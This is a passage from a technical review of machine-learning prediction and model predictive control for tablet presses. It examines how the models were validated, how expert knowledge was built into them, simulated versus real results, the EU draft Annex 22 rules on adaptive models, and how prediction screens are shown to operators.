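| Bagging | Many trees, each trained on a random resample of the batches, vote | 85% |
| Support vector machine | A boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes | 90% |
| Expert-edited rules | The branches that experts kept | 91% |
| AdaBoost | Trees built in sequence, each giving more weight to earlier mistakes | 93% |
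| Majority vote | The class that most of the five methods predict | 97% |
| Meta-classifier | A tree that uses the five predictions and the original features | 99.7% |

None of these figures measures how well the method predicts a new batch, because Gams and colleagues made their test cases by slightly changing the values of real batches. A copy with a little more moisture still has almost the same lactose, torque and drying time as the original, and keeps the original's grade. A model that had memorised the 29 batches would do well on such a test. The paper calls the altered copies test examples in one place and a bigger training dataset in another, so it is unclear whether some of them were also used for training.

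The test does measure stability, meaning whether a small change in a measurement alters the prediction. The single tree's 72% suggests that some of its thresholds lie so close to real batches that a slight change moves a batch to the wrong side. Stability matters because an operator would have good reason to distrust a screen that changed its forecast from "high quality" to "rejected" after a trivial adjustment, but a stable model can still make wrong predictions.

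The researchers chose altered copies because the usual method, leave-one-out testing, gave results close to 100%. In that method, a model is trained on 28 batches and tested on the remaining one, and the process is repeated for each batch. Near-perfect scores on so few batches are a reason to check whether information about the test batch leaked into training. If two batches came from the same powders in the same week, leaving one out still leaves a nearly identical batch in the training data. Experts who chose features and edited rules after seeing all 29 batches could also have passed on information about the batch left out. A review of inhaled medicines, *Intelligence-enabled smart inhalable biomaterials for chronic inflammatory airway diseases*, recommends dividing data so that replicate batches and near-identical formulations are not split between the training and test sets. Regulators'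 rules on independent test data address the same problem.

The comparison between methods also only weakly supports expert editing. The edited rules did much better than a single tree, which the researchers took as evidence for the value of human knowledge, but AdaBoost did slightly better than the edited rules without expert editing. Operators can read the edited rules, which is a better argument for using them.

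The last training set includes the hardness and disintegration time of the finished tablets, so the 99.7% accuracy applies only once the tablets exist. The paper gives no separate accuracy for predictions made before granulation or drying, when the operator could still change the outcome. It also reports no trial in which operators used the screen, so it doesn't show whether the screen helps them choose better settings.

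### How much 29 new batches could prove

A better test would apply the finished model to batches made afterwards. Even a perfect result would leave considerable doubt. If a model's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it predicts *n* independent batches correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

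p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model predicts all 29 batches correctly, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is 9.8%. A model that is wrong about one batch in ten would still get all 29 right about once in 21 attempts. A single mistake in 29 raises the limit to about 15%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 correct predictions in a row, and lowering it to 1% would take 299, or almost six years of production on a line that makes one batch a week.

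The uncertainty is greater for bad batches, which matter most. If only five of the 29 new batches were bad and the model identified all five, it could still miss up to 45% of bad batches. The calculation also assumes that future batches will resemble those in the test, and a new lactose supplier could make that assumption false.

### More tablets, but not always more variety

Lek later collected far more data. *Big data collection in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (Žagar and Mihelič, 2022) presents records of 1,005 production batches of a cholesterol-lowering tablet, including readings from the press every ten seconds. A model can use such data to predict small differences in how fast the tablets release the drug, but it can't learn from them to recognise a failed batch, because every batch was within its specifications.

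One way around this is to make bad tablets on purpose. In *Evaluation of Prediction Models for the Capping and Breaking Force of Tablets*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) pressed granules of metformin, a diabetes drug, at different forces and speeds and with different amounts of lubricant. They used models to predict the force needed to break a tablet and whether it would cap, meaning that its top would split off. The best models accounted for 95.9% of the variation in measured breaking force (R² = 0.959), and the best model for capping was right 97.8% of the time.

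The researchers had measurements from well over a thousand tablets, but all of one formulation, and they picked the test tablets at random. The test tablets were therefore very similar to those the model had trained on. The model's inputs included each tablet's weight and thickness, which are available only after compression. The model is useful for replacing a test that destroys the tablet, but less useful for choosing settings in advance.

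In *Development of an Intelligent Tablet Press Machine*, Kim and Han (2025) then built a related model into a press. Sensors measured the compression force, the speed and the force needed to push the tablet out of the die, and a chute diverted tablets that the model classified as defective. People decided what counted as a defect. The researchers derived the lower limit for breaking force from tests of how much weight the tablets lost in a rotating drum, and took the upper limit from the literature. Once the press was running, nobody reviewed the model's individual decisions, so it acted as an automatic sorter rather than an adviser.

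The model classified 93.7% of the 445 test tablets correctly. Calling every tablet good would have scored 75%, because most were good. The model missed 20 of the 111 defective tablets (18%) and wrongly rejected 8 of the 334 good ones. Defects are rarer on a normal line. If 1% of tablets were defective and the error rates stayed the same, the model would catch 82 of the 100 defective tablets in every 10,000 and reject about 237 good ones.

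The researchers reported a sorting accuracy of 99.43% from a trial of 700 tablets, but this shows only that the chute sorted tablets according to the model's output. They multiplied this figure by the model's accuracy to get 93.17% for the whole machine. However, they ran the trial at 10 to 75 millimetres per second, below the 80 to 107 in the training data, so the model's original accuracy may not have applied. The press made at most one tablet per second, and the researchers had yet to test the system on the fast rotary presses that factories use.

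Automation can produce training data faster. *Accelerated drug development using a digital formulator* describes a robotic system that makes and tests about 60 tablets an hour, compared with 10 to 20 on the machines that developers normally use. This helps when a new drug is scarce and nobody has made a full batch, but it doesn't show how the process will respond to next year's deliveries of raw materials.

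Hamaguchi, Adachi and Arai (2026), in *Application of AI in Tablet Development*, tested how much this matters using 1,209 hardness measurements from 388 formulations. They used their knowledge of powders to give the models extra features, such as each mixture's expected average density and spread of particle sizes. They first split the data at random, then repeated the test by training on earlier formulations and predicting later ones.

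In the random test, the extra features improved predictions of hardness and disintegration time for most models. In the test on later formulations, they could still improve predictions of hardness but could worsen those of disintegration time. A company that used only the random test might therefore add features that worsen predictions when the product changes. The researchers also calculated how far each later formulation lay from the training data. An advisory screen could use this distance to warn an operator that the training data included nothing similar.

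### Passing predictions from stage to stage

Gams and colleagues predicted the final quality directly at each stage. In *A Plant Wide Modelling Framework For The Multistage Processes*, Deebes, Mahfouf and colleagues (2025) instead predicted the material's properties after each stage and passed that prediction to the next model. They did this for a continuous pilot line at the University of Sheffield.

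The first models predicted granule size after granulation, drying and milling, and another predicted granule moisture. The last model used these predictions and the compression force to predict tensile strength, a measure of hardness that accounts for the tablet's dimensions. Linking models this way can show where a problem began. If they predict weak tablets, an operator can see whether they also predict wet or coarse granules.

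The researchers varied seven settings at three levels each. Testing every combination would have taken 2,187 runs, so they used a design that spread 81 runs evenly across the combinations. They divided the runs into five groups and predicted each group with models trained on the other four. The moisture model predicted these test runs well, with an R² of 0.94, but the best model of granule size after milling reached only 0.51. Such errors carried over into the final stage, where R² for tensile strength was 0.71 at best.

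They then added a second model, a Gaussian mixture, to predict the errors of the first. It groups past errors into several overlapping clusters, each associated with certain process conditions. For a new run, it identifies the clusters with similar conditions and corrects the prediction by their typical error. With this correction at every stage, R² for tensile strength rose to 0.90, and the typical error fell from 0.29 to 0.17 megapascals.

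The figure of 0.90 needs some caution because the paper is unclear about which errors were used to train the second model. If they included errors from the test runs, the result is too favourable. The method also uses information about uncertainty to correct a single number, but does not give the operator a range, such as "between 1.2 and 1.8 megapascals", which would show when the prediction is too uncertain to act on.

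People chose the settings and their levels, but no operator used the predictions. All 81 runs used the same powder blend from the same suppliers, so the model could not learn about variation in lactose, the feature at the top of the tree from Lek's batches. In *Modelling and Optimisation of The Continuous Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Process*, Deebes (2026) later added more readable models based on fuzzy rules, which use gradual categories such as "fairly moist" instead of sharp thresholds. The thesis also describes a search for the best settings and a practical test of the results.

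### Why past settings can give bad advice

Production records reflect both how the powder behaves and how operators react to it, and a model can fail to separate the two. For example, Mathe, Casian and Tomuta (2025), in *Multivariate Data Analysis to Assess Process Evolution and Systematic Root Causes Investigation*, studied 114 commercial batches of a product whose tablets were often too soft, and found that higher compression force was associated with softer tablets.

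This happened because staff were compensating for poor powder. When a blend compressed badly, they raised the force by 10–15% and slowed the press by 20–30%, but the tablets still came out softer than those from good blends. Advice based directly on this pattern would be to reduce the force when tablets are soft, which would normally make them softer still. Explanation methods such as SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, would not reveal the mistake, because force does help predict hardness in these data. Designed experiments like those in Sheffield avoid the problem because the researchers set the force without regard to how the powder behaved.

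Mathe and colleagues used their model to investigate the process, not to generate live recommendations. They identified four main influences: the particle size of the drug, the type of nozzle that added the liquid, how forcefully the wet granules were moved to the dryer, and how intensely they were dried. The company then introduced a new control strategy that required at least three of the four to be within a preferred range. The preferred conditions were fine drug particles, a nozzle that sprayed droplets instead of a jet, and gentler transfer and drying.

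In the 46 batches made over the next five months, average hardness was 15–20% higher than in the problem batches, and it varied less from batch to batch. Unlike the accuracy figures for the other models, this is a measured improvement in commercial tablets. But the study compared batches before and after the change and had no control group. The company had switched nozzles and reduced the drying intensity in the same production campaign, so the data cannot fully separate their effects. The result also supports having experts study a model over several months, which differs from having an operator follow its recommendations during a shift.

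### Four ways to use expert knowledge

The studies bring human knowledge into a model at different points, each with its own risk.

| Use of expertise | Example | Benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing features | Žagar and Mihelič counted stoppages of the press but excluded weekends | Fewer coincidences and more meaningful inputs | Experts leave out a cause they do not know about |
| Labelling | Three experts graded the batches for Gams and colleagues | Distinguishes a narrow pass from a clear one | The model copies the experts' disagreements and biases |
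| Editing rules | Experts kept the most reliable branches of the trees | Operators can read the rules | Experts keep the rules that confirm what they already believe |
| Setting bounds | Kim and Han set limits on breaking force | Controls what the model may accept or recommend | A badly chosen limit affects every decision |

Choosing features can add information that the raw numbers lack. For example, Žagar and Mihelič counted the tablets the press rejected during setup. A high count may mean that the powder is difficult or that the operator is inexperienced, and they expected either to affect quality. However, the model cannot distinguish between these causes, which need quite different remedies.

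Rule editing is the hardest expert contribution to maintain. Gams and colleagues acknowledged that their model could not update automatically when new batches arrived because it relied on expert tuning. The delay lets experts notice when a new rule makes no sense, but the factory needs their time whenever it retrains the model. Features and bounds can usually be kept after retraining. If experts choose them before looking at the results, the same batches can also provide a fairer test of the model.

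Bounds also help when there are few batches because they still apply when the prediction is wrong. In the system built with Lek, for example, the proven acceptable ranges meant that a bad recommendation could not move any single setting to an extreme value.

In *QbD-Based Design Space Development for Honey-Containing Traditional Chinese Medicine Tablets*, Deng, Mu and colleagues (2026) measured what expert knowledge added when they had only 37 experimental runs. They used SeDeM, an established scoring system that turns 12 powder tests into ratings of properties such as flow and compressibility. They used the ratings as model features and also required any recommended formulation to meet minimum scores, in addition to the limits on tablet quality.

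In leave-one-out tests, adding the ratings raised R² by 0.267 for disintegration time and by 0.510 for hardness, compared with models that used only the formulation. The researchers then made three new formulations, and the results were within 5% of the predictions. These findings support using expert knowledge when data are scarce, but the evidence is probably weaker than it looks. The researchers trained 180 models on the 37 runs, so the best model's score is partly due to luck. The three new formulations also came from inside the region predicted to be safe, so they did not test whether the edge of that region was correct.

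None of these studies tested how well experienced operators could predict the same batches without the model. That comparison would be easy to make. Before each batch, an operator could write down the expected grade and the reason for it without seeing the model's prediction. After a year, staff could see how often the operators and the model were each right and, more usefully, which kinds of bad batch only one of them had predicted.

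## Letting a controller adjust the press while the operator supervises

Unlike an advisory model, a closed-loop controller changes the press settings itself. Much of its mathematics is older than machine learning, but engineers use data to fit the model that predicts how the press will respond, and the system may also use data to correct that model after each batch.

### Correcting the last error

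The most familiar industrial controller is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. After each measurement, it calculates a correction to a setting such as fill depth:

u(k) = Kp × e(k) + Ki × [e(0) + e(1) + … + e(k)] + Kd × [e(k) − e(k − 1)]

Here *k* is the number of the measurement, *e(k)* is the error (the target minus the measured value), and *u(k)* is the change from the original setting. An engineer chooses the constants *Kp*, *Ki* and *Kd*, which are called gains. The proportional term responds to the current error, the integral term to the sum of all errors so far, and the derivative term to how quickly the error is changing.

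The 8-millimetre die described earlier shows why the integral term is useful. Denser granules made each tablet 10 milligrams too heavy, and each millimetre of fill depth now holds about 26 milligrams. A controller with only the proportional term and a gain of 0.03 millimetres per milligram would leave the tablets about 5.6 milligrams too heavy, because its correction shrinks as the error shrinks. The integral sum keeps growing while any error remains, so it lowers the fill depth until the weight is right.

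The same sum keeps growing when the fill depth reaches its limit and the punch cannot move further. Once the powder returns to normal, the controller keeps correcting in the wrong direction until the sum has shrunk. Engineers prevent this with a rule called anti-windup, which stops the sum from growing at the limit.

Delay is a harder problem. Researchers at Rutgers University measured it on a pilot press for *A Validated Model for Design and Evaluation of Control Architectures* (2017). The weight signal began to respond 12 seconds after a change in fill depth, then took another 6.5 seconds to complete about 63% of its change. A PID controller with high gains keeps correcting during those 12 seconds and overshoots the target. Lower gains avoid the overshoot but leave more tablets off target.

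The right gains also depend on the settings. In the Rutgers model, the force needed to break a tablet varies nonlinearly with the ratio of the fill depth to the gap between the punches. For fill depths of 5.7 to 6.15 millimetres and gaps of 3.45 to 3.55 millimetres, the model implies that a small change in this ratio has about 1.7 times as much effect at one end of the range as at the other. Gains that suit one product can therefore be too high or too low for the next.

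Badly adjusted feedback can add variation. An industrial analysis, *Tablet Press Weight Control Model* (2014), found that a press maker's built-in control of weight and force could cause significant differences in tablet weight. Companies buy the press and its controls as a package, and they had paid little attention to how the controls worked. The analysis led to changes intended to reduce the variation and favoured a separate control strategy for each product. A company can try such strategies before buying a more advanced controller.

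### Planning several moves ahead

For a press that controls tablet weight and hardness through the fill depth and the punch gap, MPC looks for the sequence of settings with the lowest total cost, *J*:

J = Σ { a × [W₀ − W(t + j)]² + b × [H₀ − H(t + j)]² } + λ × Σ { ΔF(t + j)² + ΔG(t + j)² }

*W(t + j)* and *H(t + j)* are the weight and hardness that the model predicts *j* steps after the current time *t*, and *W₀* and *H₀* are the targets. *ΔF* and *ΔG* are the changes in fill depth and punch gap at each step. The first sum covers the whole prediction period. The second covers a shorter period in which the settings may change, after which the plan holds them constant.

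Engineers choose the constants *a*, *b* and *λ*. A larger *a* makes weight errors more important relative to hardness errors, and a larger *λ* makes the controller move the settings more gently. The computer also has to keep within limits:

F(min) ≤ F ≤ F(max), G(min) ≤ G ≤ G(max), and each ΔF and ΔG within its own maximum

Similar limits can apply to the predicted weight and hardness. The review *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025) compares the model to a virtual mirror of the process, in which the computer tries out inputs before using them. The computer applies only the first step of the best plan to the press, then plans again.

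*Evaluation of a Combined MHE-NMPC Approach to Handle Plant-Model Mismatch* (Huang, Sheriff and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller tested on a simulated press at Purdue University. The controller predicted 60 seconds ahead and planned changes for the first 10. Each calculation took an average of 0.7 seconds on a laptop, fast enough to keep up with a new measurement every second.

If denser granules make the tablets too heavy, MPC can reduce the fill depth and adjust the punch gap at the same time, before the hardness changes. In the Rutgers simulation, a similar controller adjusted both settings together, so a change in fill depth caused only a small deviation in the main compression force.

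If the controller's model slightly underestimates tablet weight every time, the controller will settle on tablets that are slightly too heavy. A common solution is to add the recent prediction error to the next prediction. Huang and colleagues used the median error of the past 30 seconds. The Rutgers researchers' basic MPC also missed its target until they added a correction of this kind. Even then, it lagged when the powder density rose or fell steadily.

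### What the operator still does

The operator's work shifts from choosing each setting to supervising the conditions under which the controller can choose them, such as its targets. In a Rutgers test on a pilot press, the controller kept two compression forces at their targets, but the press could not measure weight and hardness continuously, so an operator or a higher-level computer had to translate the desired weight and hardness into target forces. The researchers warned that a change in lubricant could alter the relation between force and hardness. The controller would then hold the force steady while the tablets became softer, until someone tested them and changed the target.

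Engineers and the quality unit set the limits in advance, but the operator has to notice when the controller is approaching one. Because the controller adjusts the press to keep the tablets on target, a problem can show up in the settings without appearing in the product's measurements. For example, if the fill depth has fallen steadily for an hour, the powder may be getting denser, even if every tablet weighs the right amount.

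The press usually starts up without the controller, because the controller's model describes a running press better than one that is still filling with powder. Huang, Sheriff and colleagues (2022), in *Application of MHE-based NMPC on a Rotary Tablet Press under Plant-Model Mismatch*, ran a commercial-size press for 200 seconds before they switched the controller on. At 180,000 tablets an hour, the press would make 10,000 tablets in that time, so the company needs a rule for what to do with them. Jelsch's doctoral thesis, *From process understanding and monitoring to advanced process control* (2022), lists other conditions that a control strategy has to cover later in the run, including shutdown, sudden disturbances and the "blind" times when a hopper refills.

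When a fault occurs, the operator has more to do than the controller. In the 2022 test by Huang and colleagues, an internal alarm stopped the press twice. Control recovered quickly after each restart, but a person still has to decide whether to restart. In *Digitalization in Active Process Control of Pharmaceutical Continuous Manufacturing*, Su, Anderson-Lewis and colleagues recommend monitoring each control loop directly, because the quality of the final product is only an indirect sign of which loop has become sluggish.

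The operator's hardest decision is when to leave automatic mode. Suppose a scale begins to read 2% too high. The controller then makes every tablet 2% too light, while the screen shows the weight on target. An operator can detect the error by weighing tablets on a separate scale, or by asking why the fill depth fell when the powder had not changed. Switching to manual control is then safer than trusting the display, provided the operator has a known setting to return to.

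### Learning from one batch to the next

Some errors return in every batch. A punch may sit slightly lower than its reading indicates, or the model may consistently underestimate how much moisture affects hardness. Iterative learning control uses the errors from one batch to improve the next. Luo, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Closed-Loop Control System for the Optimization of Tablet Manufacturing Processes*, combined it with MPC. After each batch, their system updates the model:

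θ(k + 1) = θ(k) + Γ × Σ e(k, t) × φ(t)

In this formula, *k* is the batch number, and *θ(k)* contains the model's parameters, such as the predicted effect of fill depth on weight. The error *e(k, t)* is the target minus the measured value at time *t* in that batch, and *φ(t)* contains the conditions at that time, such as moisture and particle size. The learning gain *Γ* determines how much the parameters change. MPC then uses the new parameters throughout the next batch.

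In a simplified example, a system that corrects half of the last error each time reduces a repeated error of 8 milligrams to 4, then 2, then 1. But if the errors are random and unrelated from batch to batch, correcting for the last batch doesn't help the next, and the spread of the errors grows by about 15%. Luo and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the learning gains within bounds and adjusting them based on the latest batch's performance.

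Another weakness of the formula is that it updates the model using the distance from the target, although a model needs correction only when its prediction was wrong. If the fill depth reaches its limit and the tablets stay too light, the formula would change the model even if the model had predicted this correctly. The paper also mentions recursive least squares, an updating method that normally uses prediction errors, so it is unclear which errors were used to update the model in practice.

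### Large gains in a simulation

Luo and colleagues used records of more than 300 batches, made over six consecutive months, from a commercial line that makes Jianwei Xiaoshi tablets, a traditional Chinese medicine. The press had 65 punches, each 13.8 millimetres across, and made about 180,000 tablets an hour. Sensors at the feeder measured moisture and particle size, and the system collected data every two seconds.

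An automatic tester measured weight and hardness much less often, taking 10 to 20 tablets every two minutes, and the researchers used the average of each sample. The press made about 6,000 tablets between samples, so it helps that a predictive model can respond to a change in moisture before the next weight result arrives. However, the averages don't show differences between individual tablets, which matter to the patients who take them.

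The researchers summarised nine measures of particle size as two numbers that retained 99.2% of the variation. They also kept moisture as an input, despite its weak correlation with fill depth, because they knew it affects how powder flows and bonds. Their model was a linear regression that included recent weight and hardness values.

In their first simulation, MPC kept errors smaller than PID did under random noise. This is weak evidence against PID, because the PID controller used the same integral and derivative gains for weight and hardness, even though the two have different units and respond differently. The researchers do not describe how they tuned the PID controller.

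The second simulation followed the learning system through a series of batches after a change of material. The typical errors below are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Luo and colleagues report.

| Simulated batch | Typical weight error | Typical hardness error |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 25.6 mg | 37.9 N |
| 7th | 12.0 mg | 22.5 N |
| 10th | 9.0 mg | 7.7 N |
| 15th | 4.7 mg | 3.6 N |
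| 18th | 1.8 mg | 2.5 N |

The final errors are small, but the early ones would be unacceptable on a real line. The company's range for superior tablets was 784 to 816 milligrams, or 16 milligrams either side of the target, and its acceptable hardness range was 90 to 120 newtons. A factory could not sell tablets made during a learning period with typical errors of 26 milligrams and 38 newtons, so it would have to do most of the learning in simulation or start with a much better model.

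The main results come from a third simulation, in which the researchers applied their system to recorded production data. Fluctuation fell from 1.81% to 0.60% for weight and from 7.01% to 1.83% for hardness, reductions of 67% and 74%. The researchers calculated what their controller would have achieved, and they describe installing it on a press only as a future step. The paper's conclusion reports over 60% less variability than manual control, but the study did not compare an operator and the controller running the press under the same conditions.

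Such a calculation needs a model of how the press would have responded to settings that nobody used. If the controller plans with the same model, the simulation leaves out the most important difficulty, which is that a real press differs from its model. Huang and colleagues deliberately introduced such a mismatch in their 2021 simulation. Control of tablet strength became clearly worse when six parameters of the simulated press differed from the model and the controller could update only three. Luo and colleagues do not describe a comparable test of their headline result, or a separate set of batches held back to check it.

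The baseline is also uncertain, because the records reflect what both the staff and the press's own controls did, and the paper does not describe how much was manual. As with the soft tablets that Mathe and colleagues studied, past settings may partly be responses to poor powder, which makes the effects of those settings hard to estimate.

### What a fall from 1.81% to 0.60% could mean

The practical value of the weight result depends on what "fluctuation" means, and Luo and colleagues do not define it. Suppose the percentages are standard deviations and the weights follow a normal distribution centred on the target. The share within 2% of the target is then:

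share = 2 × Φ(2 / s) − 1

where *s* is the standard deviation in percent and *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. For *s* = 1.81 the share is about 73%, and for *s* = 0.60 it is 99.9%. On this reading, more than a quarter of the sample averages were outside the superior range before, and almost none would be afterwards.

The recorded weights fit this reading poorly. They ranged from 0.778 to 0.823 grams, or 2.8% below the target to 2.9% above it. With a standard deviation of 1.81%, about 12% of the averages should have fallen outside that range. The researchers removed outliers more than three standard deviations from the mean, but on this reading that would have removed only values more than 5.4% away.

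If 1.81% was instead the largest deviation in the plotted period, every average in that period was already within 2%, so the controller could not have increased the share within 2%. The two numbers are therefore consistent with either a major improvement or a wider safety margin on a line that already met its target.

*Process Model Approach to Predict Tablet Weight Variability for Direct Compression Formulations* suggests that carefully chosen settings can keep tablet weight consistent without a predictive controller. It identified press and feeder speeds that kept the relative standard deviation of tablet weight at or below 1% on both pilot and production presses. The products differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. But if individual tablets vary independently by 1%, averages of 10 to 20 tablets should vary by only 0.2% to 0.3%. A standard deviation of 1.81% in such averages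 would mean that the whole press was drifting, and better settings or ordinary weight control might correct much of that drift.

### Results from pilot and commercial lines

Tests on real equipment support MPC, but mostly for narrower tasks. The Rutgers researchers raised the target compression force from 8 to 12 kilonewtons and compared MPC with a PI controller, which is PID without the derivative term. MPC reached the new target faster and with less overshoot in the simulation, and it also did better on the pilot press. This comparison is fairer than the one by Luo and colleagues because the researchers tuned the simulated PI controller by a published method. The results for tablet weight and hardness, however, came only from simulation.

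Two other Rutgers projects dealt with parts of the same line. Singh, Sahay and colleagues (2014), in *Implementation of an advanced hybrid MPC–PID control system using PAT tools*, controlled the feeders and blender, and Bhaskar, Barros and Singh later added real-time measurement of tablet weight. In a simulation, Haas, Ierapetritou and Singh (2017), in *Advanced Model Predictive Feedforward/Feedback Control of a Tablet Press*, found that combining MPC with PID worked better than PID alone. Adding feedforward control, which responds to a measured disturbance before it affects the tablets, improved performance further.

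The 2022 Purdue test is the closest of these to the system Luo and colleagues propose, because its model also changed with new data. As the press ran, the computer re-estimated the powder's bulk density and the density at which it begins to resist compression. The controller then followed several changes in the targets for weight, force and production rate. The researchers show one representative run and do not compare the controller with an operator.

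Industrial teams have also tested MPC. Pfizer and the control company Perceptive Engineering applied it to a pilot line with three feeders, a mixer and a tablet press, as Blackwood, Mack and colleagues describe in *Application of An Advanced Process Controller*. At Novartis, Jelsch, Roggo and colleagues used it to control drug content and moisture from the feeders to the dryer for two products (*Advanced process automation of a pharmaceutical continuous wet granulation line*, 2023). Some process parameters needed new response tests for each product, so a company cannot copy a controller from one medicine to another without further testing.

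The strongest evidence from commercial production concerns the steps before the press. Pfizer had a product whose granules often flowed and compressed too poorly for the press to run at full speed. In *GMP Implementation of Advanced Process Control in Tablet Manufacturing* (American Pharmaceutical Review), the company describes introducing MPC for wet granulation and drying. During granulation, the controller changed the impeller speed so that the torque followed a planned curve. During drying, it adjusted the air temperature and flow according to the estimated moisture.

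Engineers had optimised the dryer settings beforehand and stored them in a table, which the controller consulted as the moisture changed. It used the more reliable of two moisture estimates, one from a near-infrared probe and the other from a model based on heat and mass. The model was useful because powder tended to coat the probe, and cleaning it by hand was impractical in routine production. Operators acknowledged alarms on their usual screen, and the system returned to the standard recipe if a critical part failed.

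Drying time fell by 24% and became more consistent. Tablet weight and hardness varied less than in earlier batches, and every batch made with the new system ran at maximum press speed. These are real production gains, although Pfizer compared batches before and after the change without a simultaneous control group, and the article does not give the number of batches. The results also suggest that a company with an unstable press should examine its granules before replacing the press controller.

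| Work | Scale | What the system controlled | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Simulation on production records | Tablet weight and hardness | Fluctuation down 67% and 74% |
| Haas and colleagues | Simulation | Tablet weight and hardness | Better than PID alone |
| *A Validated Model for Design and Evaluation of Control Architectures* | Simulation and pilot | Compression force | Better than PI |
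| Singh and colleagues | Pilot | Feeding and blending | Better than PID |
| Huang and colleagues (2022) | Pilot, on a commercial-size press | Weight, forces and production rate | Followed new targets and recovered after stops |
| Jelsch and colleagues | Industrial plant | Drug content and moisture | Accurate control for two products |
| American Pharmaceutical Review | Production | Granulation and drying | Drying time down 24%, less tablet variation |

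No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to report measured results from a learning controller on a live commercial tablet press. The 2026 review *AI-driven pilot platforms and computational pharmaceutics* uses a pilot granulation line under near-GMP conditions as its worked example of AI process control. Companies may be using such controllers without publishing the results, in which case outsiders cannot judge any gains.

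### Comparing a controller with an operator

To compare the operator and the controller fairly, a company could divide one lot of granules into pairs of containers and run one container of each pair under the operator and the other under the controller, in random order. Every run would use the same starting settings and press speed. Staff could add a planned disturbance, such as slightly denser granules, because they would learn little about either method from an undisturbed run.

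The operator should be experienced with the product and see the same sensor readings as the controller. In the system that Luo and colleagues designed, the controller receives frequent readings of moisture and particle size. If the operator sees only a weight result every two minutes, part of any difference between the operator's results and the controller's comes from the sensors. A third set of runs with the press's ordinary weight control would show whether model predictive control improves on the company's existing equipment.

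Laboratory staff who do not know which method made the tablets should test them individually. Useful measures include the share of tablets outside the limits, the largest deviation from the target and the time to recover from a disturbance. Huang and colleagues used the last two in their 2021 simulation because they describe product quality more directly than an average error.

The test also has to count rejected tablets. A controller can appear to reduce variation if the press removes more bad tablets before anyone measures them. In a hypothetical run of a million tablets, an operator who rejects 0.5% loses 5,000, while a controller that rejects 2% loses 20,000, even if the remaining tablets are more uniform.

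If an operator intervenes during a difficult run, that run should still count towards the controller's results, with the intervention recorded. Leaving it out would remove the cases in which the controller performed worst. Medical researchers do something similar when they analyse patients according to the treatment originally assigned to them.

The number of runs matters more than the number of readings, since thousands of readings from one run share the same powder and operator. If neither method were better, the chance that one or the other would win all six pairs is 1 in 32. Estimating the size of the advantage would require more pairs, products and operators.

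In the EU, part of this comparison could become a regulatory expectation. The draft Annex 22 from PIC/S states that a model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well that process performs. A simulated gain over an undefined "manual" baseline would not show this.

### Can a model learn between batches and remain static?

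The EU draft excludes models that keep learning during use from critical applications, and a controller that sets tablet weight is clearly critical. The system that Luo and colleagues propose looks borderline at first. Its parameters change only after a batch has finished, so one could argue that each batch uses a new static model.

The draft's wording makes this argument difficult. It defines a static model as one whose parameters have been "finally set", with no further adaptation to new data. A system that automatically replaces its parameters after every batch does not fit this definition, even if they stay fixed during each batch. The draft also requires staff to document any change to a model, evaluate whether it needs retesting, and justify any decision not to retest. With 300 batches in six months, they would have to do this 11 or 12 times a week.

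Learning between batches is compatible with the draft if each update goes through change control before use, like any other retrained model. This slows learning. The 18 rounds in the simulation by Luo and colleagues would take about 11 days at the line's recorded pace, but a year and a half with monthly updates. However, each monthly update could use about 50 batches, so the model might need fewer rounds.

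The delay makes sense because a learning system treats a faulty measurement as evidence about the press. If a hardness tester gradually begins to read too low, automatic updates can build the fault into the model, and the error may remain after someone repairs the tester. Huang and colleagues warned in 2022 about a related problem, updating parameters when sensor readings are degraded or missing. An advantage of their updates was that bulk density has a physical meaning, so an operator can check it by weighing a known volume of powder. Operators have no similar check for a regression coefficient.

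Regulators could also approve a learning procedure in advance, with fixed bounds on how far each parameter may move and automatic tests before each update takes effect. The published draft of Annex 22 does not provide for this in critical uses. EMA asked the experts at its 2026 workshop how the annex could accommodate adaptive models and how companies should validate them.

In the meantime, a company can run the learning system without letting it control anything. After each batch, the system would update its model and compare the new predictions for the next batch with the approved model's. If the updated predictions were better in 18 of 20 batches, the quality unit would have a reason to consider a new version. With only 11 better, the company would have learned that most of the approved model's errors do not repeat.

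## Showing operators predictions, reasons and alarms

The same model can help or hinder an operator, depending on how the screen presents its output. The designer has to decide how precisely to state a prediction, whether to recommend a setting or let the operator try several, how to give reasons, and when to interrupt the operator's other work.

### A number, a range or a tool for trying settings

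Operators can't judge how reliable a prediction is from a single number. Suppose a model predicts a hardness of 96 newtons for the next tablets, and the lower limit is 90. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 newtons, about 95% of results will fall between 92 and 100, and the chance of a result below the limit is about 0.1%. With a standard deviation of 7 newtons, the range widens to 82 to 110 and the chance rises to about 20%. An operator who sees only "96" would treat both cases alike. Showing the wider range gives the operator a reason to test some tablets before changing a setting.

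A what-if tool, like the screen on which Gams and colleagues let operators try out settings, takes longer to use than a recommended setting but shows how much each setting affects the prediction. If every fill depth from 9.5 to 9.7 millimetres gives nearly the same prediction, the operator can leave the press as it is. Such a tool is more useful in the hour before a batch than when a fault occurs during one.

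The reasons given for a prediction are usually rules or feature contributions. A rule states a condition and the expected result, such as "if moisture is below 1.5% and compression force is above 14 kilonewtons, expect tablets to split". A feature contribution is a number that shows how much one input raised or lowered the prediction. Many models contain no readable rules, so designers often use contributions. SHAP and LIME are common methods of calculating them.

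### SHAP and LIME on one rejected tablet

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model uses only two features, granule moisture and compression force. It rejects a tablet because it predicts an 80% risk of splitting, compared with 10% for the average tablet. The granules were unusually dry and the compression force unusually high.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. It starts from the average prediction, adds the tablet's features one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. The result depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

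φ(i) = average over all orders of [ v(earlier features and i) − v(earlier features) ]

Here *φ(i)* is the contribution of feature *i*, and *v* is the model's average prediction when the listed features have this tablet's values and the other features have values from other tablets. Suppose dry granules alone give a predicted risk of 30% and high force alone gives 20%.

| Order | Added by dry granules | Added by high force |
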